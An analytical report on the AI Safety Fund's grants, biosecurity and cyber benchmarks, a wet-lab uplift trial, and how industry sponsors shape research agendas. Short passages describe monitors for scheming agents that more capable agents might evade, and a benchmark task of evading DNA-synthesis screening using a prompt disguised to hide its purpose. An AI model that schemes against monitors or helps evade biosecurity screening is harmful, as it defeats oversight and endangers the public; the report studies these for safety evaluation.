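Roughly $2.8 million was left from a $12 million total, before running costs. That would have paid for about six more grants of the second-round size, and the Fund had over 100 proposals to choose from. Meridian had said in the AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* that it might exceed its target of eight to ten grants for biosecurity and cybersecurity if the proposals were good. Judging by their titles, seven or eight of the second-round projects are on those subjects. The evaluators may have thought few of the proposals were good enough, or the Forum may have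 wanted to keep money for the narrowly scoped work it planned next.

In the letter that opens the annual report, the Forum's executive director writes that the Forum allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the Fund, but the two rounds of grants total roughly $800,000 less than that. The report doesn't break down the larger figure, which may include a laboratory study that the Forum paid for separately, administration, or money set aside but not yet awarded.

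### The second-round projects

The first round is hard to classify because the annual report names only two of the twelve recipients, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. It describes the round as a whole only by subject: evaluations of biological safety, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI.

For the second round, the Frontier Model Forum published every recipient and project title, but not the size of each grant. The table below uses the titles to sort the projects by time horizon. "Could carry over" means that the results might still be useful for systems well beyond today's. If a title gave some reason to choose the longer of two horizons, the project is listed under the longer one, so the round looks as long-term as the titles allow.

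| Recipient | Project | Subject | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Biosecurity and agents | Test of current models |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks | Biosecurity | Test of current models |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed by AI | Probably biosecurity | Test of current models |
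| California Institute of Technology | Detecting proteins that mimic biological threats | Biosecurity | Safeguard for current models (doubtful) |
| Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI | Cybersecurity | Test of current models |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems | Cybersecurity | Test of current models |
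| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Cybersecurity | Test of current models |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safety and their attackers | Attacks on models | Test of current models (doubtful) |
| Apollo Research | Monitors for scheming agents | Agents | Could carry over (doubtful) |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents | Agents | Could carry over (doubtful) |
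| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents | Agents | Could carry over (doubtful) |

Seven of the eleven are tests of current models, one is a safeguard, and three could carry over.

Apollo Research's project could be classed as either short-term or long-term research. An AI agent is *scheming* if it secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share while appearing to cooperate. A company could attach a monitor for scheming to its agents now as a safeguard, but the worry is mainly about more capable agents. Apollo's monitors are "black box", meaning that they rely on what an agent writes and does and don't need access to its internal workings. A company could therefore move such a monitor to a new model fairly easily, but it might not still work, because a more capable agent might be better at hiding what it was doing.

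The Institute for Decentralized AI's project arguably has a longer horizon too. Developers already run groups of agents, so they could use a method for supervising those groups immediately. They will need it more as the agents become more numerous and more skilled, and the word "scalable" in the project's title suggests that the institute is planning for that.

The Toronto researchers are studying sanctioning, in which members of a group punish those who break its rules. Their experiments have to use existing models, so the results may apply only to those models. A more general finding about how groups of artificial agents keep order could also apply to later models.

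The remaining doubts concern projects in the shorter-term categories. Caltech's detector would presumably help someone recognise a dangerous protein, including one designed with AI. Because it isn't a safeguard inside an AI model, it would go out of date when the design tools improved, rather than when a new chatbot appeared. FAR.AI's study measures only current models if it produces a single snapshot, but if the team measures how the gap changes as models get larger, the trend could help predict how vulnerable later models will be.

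Depending on how one classifies the doubtful cases, anywhere from zero to five projects could count as having a longer horizon. But none of the titles suggests mathematical theory or conceptual work on systems that nobody has built yet.

### Ten months from proposal to award

Proposals were due in January 2025, but the Forum didn't make the awards until November. Meridian's closure must explain some of the delay. It can't easily explain the first part, because the earliest proposals had already been waiting more than three months when Meridian announced it was closing.

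When applicants were writing their proposals, one of the strongest models was OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that began on 26 June 2025 with the leading models of three companies, including Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. None of these had been available in January. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, during the trial. By the time of the awards in November, GPT-5 was three months old and Google had just released Gemini 3 Pro.

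A team can run the same questions on a newer model without much trouble, but if the questions it planned were difficult for o1 and are easy for GPT-5, it needs harder ones. The delay probably did less damage to Toronto's project, which depends less on which model is the strongest. So a slow decision could do the most damage to the projects with the shortest horizons, which make up most of the round.

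The laboratory trial held all eight weeks of its sessions, from June to August, while the Fund's applicants were still waiting. The Forum was one of the trial's direct funders, so it could evidently support a fast-moving project that way.

A one-year project that started in November 2025 would end around November 2026, so it is too early to judge the second round by its results. The Fund's main products so far come from the first round.

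### The Virology Capabilities Test

Each of the 322 troubleshooting questions in SecureBio's benchmark comes with a list of statements, and to get any credit the model has to select all the correct ones and none of the others. A question with five statements has 32 possible selections, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

This scoring helps explain why the human results look so poor. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reports an average of 22% for human experts. In SecureBio's April 2025 paper on the test, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, twice the experts' average. The experts answered questions chosen to suit their specialties, so the comparison didn't put them at a disadvantage in that respect.

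OpenAI, one of the Fund's backers, used that study's test to examine how dangerous a model with published weights could become. Companies outside the Fund use it too. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models that isn't a member of the Forum, included it in the safety evaluation of its first model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models, each of which was tested on the full set of questions three times. Reflection used a text-only version with 279 questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original. Experts average 21.1% on the text-only version.

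The same report also gives open models' results on a companion test, SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge. The scoring is just as strict, and 33% is enough to beat the median expert. All 13 models did so, with scores from 43.2% to 59.3%. Kimi K3 scored highest, and Beam came eighth with 48.5%. Strong results on this kind of question are therefore no longer confined to models from the companies that paid for the Fund.

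Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", its term for a model that doesn't materially add to the dangers from comparable open-weight models. It also drew on several other evaluations, and its reasoning is defensible, because withholding one model does little if others like it are freely available. But under this approach a high score need not count against a release if competitors' models score just as high, and SecureBio, which supplies the measurement, can't control how a company uses it.

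*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on how much AI models help beginners, which a model's own high score doesn't show. Novices attempted several sets of computer-based biology problems, including SecureBio's virology test, with either AI models or only ordinary internet access.

Across all the benchmarks, AI raised the novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so they got somewhat more than three times as many questions right. The headline figure of 4.16 times is higher because its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two percentages. Novices with AI often scored close to or above experts. The one exception to this improvement was a set of long-form virology questions, on which novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, a difference too small to mean much.

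### From answering questions to doing the work

SecureBio's second-round grant is for tests of agents, which can use software and complete a task themselves. SecureBio has already published one such benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight leading models on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that can be joined together, disguising a sequence from DNA suppliers' screening, and writing code for a laboratory robot.

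ABC-Bench can't be solely the result of the second-round grant. Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on its tasks in 2025 model cards (the documents in which companies describe a new model and its safety tests), and some of the cards that Liu and colleagues cite came out well before the November awards. The grant may have helped to finish or extend the work, but SecureBio would need to confirm that.

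For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for each one they finished. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.33 on designing fragments, 0.22 on evading screening and 0.20 on programming the robot. Every model did better than the median biologist on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on designing fragments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on programming the robot.

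The models were weakest at evading screening, for which there is no published procedure. Liu and colleagues wrote the prompt for this task to conceal its malicious purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, rarely refused anything. The results therefore reflect safeguards as well as skill, although refusals make skill harder to measure.

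Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task with real equipment. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the code, a person passed any error messages back to it, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The trial was small and used a commercial kit that included the instructions and the DNA to be joined. Still, it shows that a model can sometimes produce a physical result without relying on a person's manual skill.

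### The bacterial benchmark

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that a legitimate researcher might have, assuming that a malicious one would have them too. Nemesys Insights took a more direct approach and wrote its prompts to follow the "threat chain", the steps between wanting to cause harm with bacteria and doing so. In its June 2025 update, the Frontier Model Forum said this would help people identify where a model could do the most harm and which safeguards to put first.

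A test like this should be more informative about misuse than general biology questions, but it is also riskier to publish. The framework was complete by June 2025, but its hazard review was still pending when the Forum's annual report came out. SecureBio's test had been in use for months by then.

At least part of the method has since been published. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, cites a publication on the framework's "task-query architecture", which turns the tasks in the threat chain into questions. That publication is numbered "I", so its authors presumably planned others.

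Outside researchers have begun to criticise the framework, which they couldn't do before it was published. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) credits the framework, which it attributes to Ackerman and colleagues, with moving beyond tests of information towards more realistic threats. Its main objection is that the framework treats tasks separately, with no explicit scale for judging when a model's help becomes more serious and no general account of how misuse develops from beginning to end. For its own comparison, the paper uses WMDP, an older and better-known benchmark, as the most standard reference point.

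That choice shows one drawback of a restricted test. A benchmark becomes a standard partly because many people have run it and published their scores. If Nemesys limits access to its prompts, fewer people will run it and publish scores, even if its questions are better. Companies' safety teams could still find it very useful privately, but outsiders would find it harder to check the results they reported.

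### The wet-lab trial

In the same June 2025 update, the Forum announced that it was jointly funding a large wet-lab study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. A *wet lab* is a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials. The Forum presented the study separately from the benchmarks it had supported through the Fund.

This was the trial by Hong and colleagues. Its design matches the Forum's description, and its funding statement lists the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Packard Foundation also backs the Fund, but the statement doesn't list the Fund itself, so the trial is better understood as a related Forum project than as one of the 23 grants.

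Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical work of making a virus. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included some they didn't need, but no training in how to do the tasks. The AI models came without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous answers, so the trial tested the models' abilities more than what an ordinary customer would get.

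The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The trial had too few successes to establish whether AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the result is weak evidence against a moderate effect, though decent evidence against a dramatic one.

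There are some signs of a moderate effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The team didn't adjust for having tested several outcomes, so one result below the usual 0.05 threshold shouldn't carry too much weight. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team monitored.

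Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI would make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a sizeable benefit.

In the computer-based study, by contrast, novices had more than tripled their accuracy. Hong and colleagues suggest that test questions leave out much of what is difficult in a laboratory, and that beginners may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them the wrong DNA fragments and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

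Lack of practice with AI is another possible explanation. Everyone had four hours of training in using it, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, though, which is some evidence that more use wouldn't have been enough.

These results apply to the models of mid-2025, and an experiment with later ones could turn out differently. They are still a good reason not to treat a score on the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of danger. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly because they scored well on the test, but the models provided a modest benefit at most.

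### Who reviewed the trial before publication

When it announced the study, the Forum said that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results, and that the review would determine whether and when they were published. This is a reasonable precaution for research on making viruses, but the board could misuse its power over publication.

The board wasn't entirely independent of the funders. Hong and colleagues disclose that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, which authorised publication. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, is among the ten members they list. They say the funders were consulted on parts of the study's design but had no authority over it. In their acknowledgements, they thank staff from all six of the Forum's member companies for help with the study's design and operations.

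Several safeguards made it hard to change the trial's result quietly. The team registered its main question before the participants started, and its analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. The people who assessed the samples didn't know whose they were, and the analysis code is public. After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the team lowered the standard for success in the virus task because participants had received too little material to reach the original one.

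None of this would have stopped the board from delaying or withholding the paper. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session on 22 August 2025, which isn't long for a trial of this size. But the finding was fairly comfortable for companies that sell AI models, so the board's approval is weak evidence of what would have happened if most of the AI group had succeeded.

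## How sponsors influence which questions are studied

An agenda effect happens before anybody runs a trial, so it leaves no suppressed paper to find. This makes it harder to detect than a result effect, such as a board withholding a finished trial because the findings were unwelcome.

Alice Fabbri and colleagues examined projects that food companies had sponsored on the causes of conditions such as obesity and diabetes. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* identifies the sponsors as Coca-Cola and Mars. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The exercise studies could all be honest and correct, since inactivity does harm people's health. But there were about four times as many projects on inactivity as on processed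 food, whichever does more harm. Peer reviewers wouldn't notice this imbalance, because they check one study at a time.

The same nutrition paper cites an estimate that industry-funded studies report only 3.2% more positive findings than other studies. Someone who checked only whether the results favoured sponsors would therefore have found little.

### Where a sponsor can act

Sponsors can first influence research through the choice of topic. In November 2018, a month after Canada legalised cannabis, two Canadian universities announced research chairs funded by cannabis companies. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, their subjects included the plant's medicinal potential and its possible role in addressing the opioid crisis. These are reasonable subjects, but a public health department with the same money might have started with addiction or road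 accidents.

A sponsor can also choose a researcher who already holds the view it favors, so it doesn't need to tell them what to conclude. It may control materials that the researcher needs, such as an unreleased drug or company records of how customers use a product. It may have a right to delay or block publication. It also decides whether to renew the grant, so a researcher who hopes for renewal has a reason to avoid annoying the sponsor, even if nobody mentions it. Little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek industry money, according to *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of early-career funding from the alcohol industry.

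Some choices, such as what to compare a drug with, affect both the research agenda and the results. *The intersections of industry* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show quite accurately that the drug works, but not whether it works better than a competitor's drug, which is often what a doctor wants to know.

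### Evidence on results

The best evidence that sponsorship affects results comes from medicine. In a 2017 systematic review for Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues examined 75 studies of sponsorship in drug and device research. Those studies compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

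*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* recounts that an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, also found that industry-sponsored studies were less likely to report harms. The 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to show a difference either way.

These ratios don't measure dishonesty. Lundh and colleagues found that the industry trials were about as sound as the others on most standard checks, and better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that sponsors can still influence a well-run trial through how they frame its question and how fully they report it. Companies may also save their expensive trials for drugs they already expect to succeed. In that case, part of the apparent result effect is an agenda effect, because the sponsor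 chose questions to which the answer was likely to be yes.

More recent figures show a similar pattern. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison doesn't include trials without industry money, and successful treatments probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than in medicine as a whole. The gap between them is still evidence that a second funder makes some difference.

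### Evidence on the agenda

Fewer studies examine how sponsors influence research agendas. In 2018 Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review, which maps existing research without combining the results into one number. They found 36 papers. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies favoured work on products and activities they could sell. Seven used internal company documents to describe how industries had moved whole fields towards topics that helped their legal and political positions. In the other ten, researchers discussed their own experience, and most knew that a sponsor could influence their priorities.

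The evidence is thin partly because agenda effects are hard to measure. Researchers can look for a result effect by comparing two trials of the same drug with different sponsors. To find an agenda effect, they would have to compare the research that was done with the research people would have done if the money had come from somewhere else, which nobody can observe.

Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether universities' ties to industry distort academic agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* criticises both sides for relying on surveys, interviews and case studies, because researchers may not notice what has influenced them. It also points out that a company's interests can affect the work of academics the company never pays. If the best-funded groups in a field all work on one problem, a young researcher with no company money may choose it too, because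 work on that problem is more likely to lead to jobs and publications.

### The Health Effects Institute

If the danger is that sponsors choose which questions are studied, one remedy is to let someone else decide how to spend their money. The US government and the vehicle industry tried this in 1980.

A 1977 law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), by Greenbaum, president of the Health Effects Institute, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". The two sides therefore founded the institute, a non-profit, to do the research for both. Half of its core funds come from the government, according to the EPA, and most of the rest from vehicle makers. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986),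 a review for Congress, counted 24 manufacturers among the funders. The government's share for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

The institute has one committee that chooses and oversees studies and another that reviews the results, and the sponsors sit on neither. Because a finding that pleases the vehicle makers may annoy the regulator, and vice versa, the institute has less to gain from pleasing either.

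The institute's best-known test came in 2000, after industry critics had challenged two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data, and the team largely confirmed the findings. The result was unwelcome to companies that were paying about half of the institute's core costs.

The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) goes too far in claiming that joint funding "ensures" independence. Two sponsors with opposed interests can keep each other from influencing the answers, but both may prefer that some questions not be studied. The institute's sponsors also agreed on its subject at the start, when they chartered it to study the health effects of vehicle emissions and other pollutants, a subject that doesn't include whether cities should have fewer cars.

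### The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

The second design had only one sponsor. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in April 2010, BP committed $500 million over ten years to research on the spill's effects, through the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI). GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* (2011), a contract between BP and an alliance of the five Gulf states, let each party appoint ten of the research board's 20 members. Members needed recognised research credentials and couldn't be BP employees.

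| Where a sponsor can act | BP's power under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Topic | Had to agree to any change in the five research themes, and to approve each call for proposals |
| Grantee | No say over individual proposals, but could remove its own appointees to the board at any time |
| Materials | Little, since researchers could take their own samples from the Gulf |
| Publication | No right of approval, apart from rules on intellectual property |
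| Renewal | No say over individual projects, but could leave the arrangement if its concerns about quality, purpose or misuse of funds weren't resolved within 90 days |

BP therefore had a good deal of control over the agenda but very little over individual grants. If the board couldn't reach a consensus, it needed a two-thirds majority, or 14 of its 20 members, to award a grant. BP's ten appointees couldn't do that by themselves, though they could have blocked a grant by voting together.

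The terms suited long projects because, under the agreement, grants were expected to last at least three years, subject to a yearly review by the board. BP kept one unusual protection by requiring grantees to get its consent before accepting other money that would open their work to freedom-of-information requests.

GoMRI's final accounts show $413.1 million spent on research, $50.8 million on administration, and the rest on data archiving and outreach. GoMRI reports that its grantees produced 2,150 journal articles. *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021) describes the board as having complete discretion over what to fund. For example, BP had expected large consortia to do the research, but the board also made grants to individual investigators and small teams. This account comes from people involved in the programme, so it is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be.

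The five themes of the research BP paid for were where the oil went, how it broke down, its effects on the environment, its effects on public health, and better technology for responding to spills. The findings could embarrass BP, but none of the themes covered why wells blow out or how to drill more safely.

That omission is more interesting when compared with a second programme's list of subjects. When BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, settled criminal charges over the spill, the Justice Department directed $500 million of the money to the National Academy of Sciences for a separate Gulf Research Program. The settlements limited the companies' involvement, and the first subject on the programme's list is "oil system safety", according to the National Academies' *The Gulf Research Program* (2014). The programme has until 2043 to spend the money.

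The programme whose themes BP had to approve left out drilling safety, while the one that prosecutors requested put it first. This looks as if BP influenced which topics were studied, but there are other explanations. BP's board drew its themes from meetings of scientists who were trying to deal with oil already in the water, and the later programme may have focused on drilling safety because the earlier one had left it out.

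### The tobacco industry's research council

An independent board doesn't help much if the sponsor benefits from the research whatever it finds. American cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. An advisory board of outside scientists awarded its grants, and many of the university researchers who received them did respectable work.

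Much of that work was basic research into how cancer and other diseases develop and had little bearing on whether cigarettes caused them. Meanwhile, the companies could tell the public that scientists were still investigating. The council also paid for "special projects" that bypassed the advisory board and that the industry's lawyers helped select.

Outsiders learned how this worked only because lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of internal documents, more than 70 million pages according to *The ‘snowball effect’*. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, about research on secondhand smoke, also says that nobody could have traced the industry's methods without those documents. On its own, a list of the council's grants would have looked like a generous programme of basic science.

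The tobacco case also suggests that company money does not always favor short-term research, and that a fund with a long horizon is not necessarily independent of its sponsors. The cigarette companies wanted delay, so research that might pay off in 20 years suited them.

### Company money in AI research

For AI, the evidence comes mostly from counting papers and citations. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) identified the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences using the papers' acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, industry funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The industry figure is a lower bound, because some authors forget to acknowledge money and others receive computing time instead.

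Gnewuch and Ruas's main result is that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are not quite comparable, because Gnewuch and Ruas appear to have divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers, which sets a different citation threshold for each group. Industry's h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each, so an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited. The threshold was 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for unfunded ones. The median number of citations is a fairer comparison, and it is still highest for industry-funded papers, at 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones. Company money may have helped, or companies may have picked teams that were already doing well.

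Gnewuch and Ruas also call industry-funded research insular. Industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than the average across funding types. But the tendency to cite papers in the same funding category is even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers.

Industry-funded research cites slightly more recent work than other research, which is the finding that sounds most relevant to research horizons. The papers it cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for research with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded research, a difference of at most about three months. Industry money is concentrated in language processing and computer vision, where methods change quickly, and this could account for such a small difference.

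Even a large gap in reference age would be weak evidence about time horizon, because the age of a paper's references depends on the earlier work it uses, not on how soon its results can be applied. A proof about agents that nobody has built yet might cite only last year's papers, and a safety test for next month's release might rely on statistics from the 1930s.

Judging by the fields that papers cite, research with public or charitable money leaned more towards theory than industry-funded research did. But unfunded research resembled industry-funded research in this respect, so company money can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps public funders prefer theory.

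None of this concerns safety research in particular. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors at five leading companies or six American universities. They used an AI model to help classify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They sorted papers by the authors' employers, not by funder, so a university project with a company grant counts as academic.

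Companies increasingly focused their research on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues call this "pre-deployment" work because it examines models under laboratory conditions, even if the models are already on sale. They found much less research on what happens when people use the products. After they adjusted for shared authorship, only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with what they considered high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

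The 4% and 6% are so close that the universities have hardly filled the gap. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 to eight). On accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, the numbers were nearly equal, at 28 and 24. One would expect companies' research to be strongest on accuracy, because customers complain about a product that makes things up. But these numbers come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, and companies may study misinformation without publishing what they find.

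Strauss and colleagues blame this pattern partly on commercial incentives and partly on a concern with existential risk, which they think puts "speculative future dangers" ahead of present harms. This is partly the opposite of the complaint a theorist might make about the Fund. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation sponsors both Strauss and colleagues and the Fund, so at least one of the Fund's backers has paid for research that criticises the companies' priorities.

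### How far the medical evidence applies to AI safety

The Cochrane ratios can't be applied directly to AI because they depend on agreement about which result favours the sponsor. That is usually obvious in a drug trial, but less so when a model gets a high score on a test of dangerous virology knowledge. The score could bring calls for regulation, but it could also impress customers who want a capable scientific assistant. Anyone repeating the Cochrane exercise for AI evaluations would first have to decide whether a high score counts as favourable.

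In medicine, different sponsors run many trials of similar products, so the trials can be compared. The evidence on industry funding is strongest for clinical trials, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* says that less is known about how industry money affects basic science. Research on supervising future models is probably closer to basic science than to a drug trial.

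AI companies have more control than drug companies in some respects. They can change a model after a researcher has tested it, and they hold the records of how people use it. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies that give academics access to such data typically want to approve what gets published. A team that only needs to send questions to a public chatbot has more freedom, which may draw outside researchers towards testing even when no company is paying them.

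The evidence on agendas applies more easily because it rests on a simpler idea, that sponsors tend to pay for answers they can use. Which answers are useful depends on the sponsor. Drug companies wanted trials of their own products, Coca-Cola and Mars paid for research on exercise, and cigarette companies wanted questions that would stay open for decades. Predicting which way AI companies would push a research fund therefore requires knowing what they need from it.

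## Whether company money explains the focus on testing current models

AI companies need to know what their models can do, so a fund they back might be expected to pay for tests. But the companies could benefit from a focus on testing without having chosen it. If a $10 million fund launched in the same month by philanthropists alone would have paid for much the same research, company money explains little about the choice.

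### The White House pledge

The best evidence about motive comes from the companies. On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies, including all four that later backed the Fund, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was a pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. When the Frontier Model Forum launched the Fund that October, it called the Fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment".

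The Forum took its wording from the White House's public summary, which survives in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is narrower. Under the fourth commitment, "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", the companies promised "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", or to include AI in their existing programmes that paid people for reporting software bugs. They didn't mention research grants.

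Unlike a bounty, which rewards someone who has already found a flaw, the Fund pays people in advance, mostly to develop ways of finding flaws. Outsiders can't report a dangerous ability unless they have a way to detect it. The Forum made roughly this argument at the launch, when it said the money would help outside researchers evaluate and understand frontier systems.

The first commitment fits the Fund better. In it, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their new models for biological, chemical, cyber and other dangers. They also committed to advancing research on evaluations, which the text describes as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Biology and cybersecurity later became the subjects of two of the Fund's three calls.

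But the commitment also covers research on interpretability and on making models harder to misuse, so a fund for interpretability would also have met it. The pledge gave the companies a reason to pay for tests, but it doesn't explain why they paid for so little else.

In the joint statement that founded the Forum on 26 July, which survives as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies listed six research areas, including interpretability and scalable oversight, and promised a "strong focus initially" on a public library of evaluations and benchmarks. The Forum didn't name any philanthropic partner until three months later, so the emphasis probably began with the companies or in their talks with the White House, though it isn't publicly known when the philanthropists joined the discussions.

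### What the companies gain

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three reasons for a company to do safety research: its reputation, regulation, and making its products more useful. Evaluations can serve all three. A company can cite a good result when it claims that a model is safe, although a bad result hurts its reputation. It can use tests to satisfy regulators, and it can influence what the tests measure by helping to develop them. Preparing a model for a difficult test can also teach the company how to get better performance from it.

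Forum members need tests for a more specific purpose, applying their safety frameworks. These company policies on severe risks set out which dangerous abilities would call for stronger safeguards, so a company has to measure those abilities to apply its policy. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on where the threshold for biology should be. A shared test from an outside group like SecureBio also means that each company doesn't have to defend a test of its own.

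The companies probably stood to gain some credit with governments too. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) pointed out that the commitments included outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. By paying outsiders to develop tests, the companies could show progress on scrutiny without accepting an auditor.

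Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may prefer tests that are easy to pass, and that outside testers who want more work may provide them, as some financial auditors have done. The Virology Capabilities Test doesn't look like an example, because the high score of OpenAI's model makes it harder for the company to argue that the model is safe to release.

Speculative research offers the companies much less. Delaney and colleagues use the heading "safety by design" for attempts to build AI on safer foundations than current methods provide, including the mathematical theory of agents. They expect this research to attract little public attention and do little for current or near-future products. Regulators can't easily require it, at least until it produces something. A provably safe system might also be less capable at first.

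Some longer-term work could harm a company. Researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so that they can study how deception works and whether safety methods remove it. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies may worry that such experiments will encourage new regulation, or that a court will later treat them as proof that a company knew its products could be dangerous. Research on the theory of agents carries less of that risk, but a company would have little reason to propose it.

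### Governments and philanthropists

The Fund launched a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, as Information Age's *$10m AI Safety Fund launched by GenAI consortium* noted. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most advanced models to share the results of their safety tests with the US government. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, and testing was a central part of their work. Governments wanted tests and few good ones existed, so a philanthropist with no connection to the companies could reasonably have paid for some.

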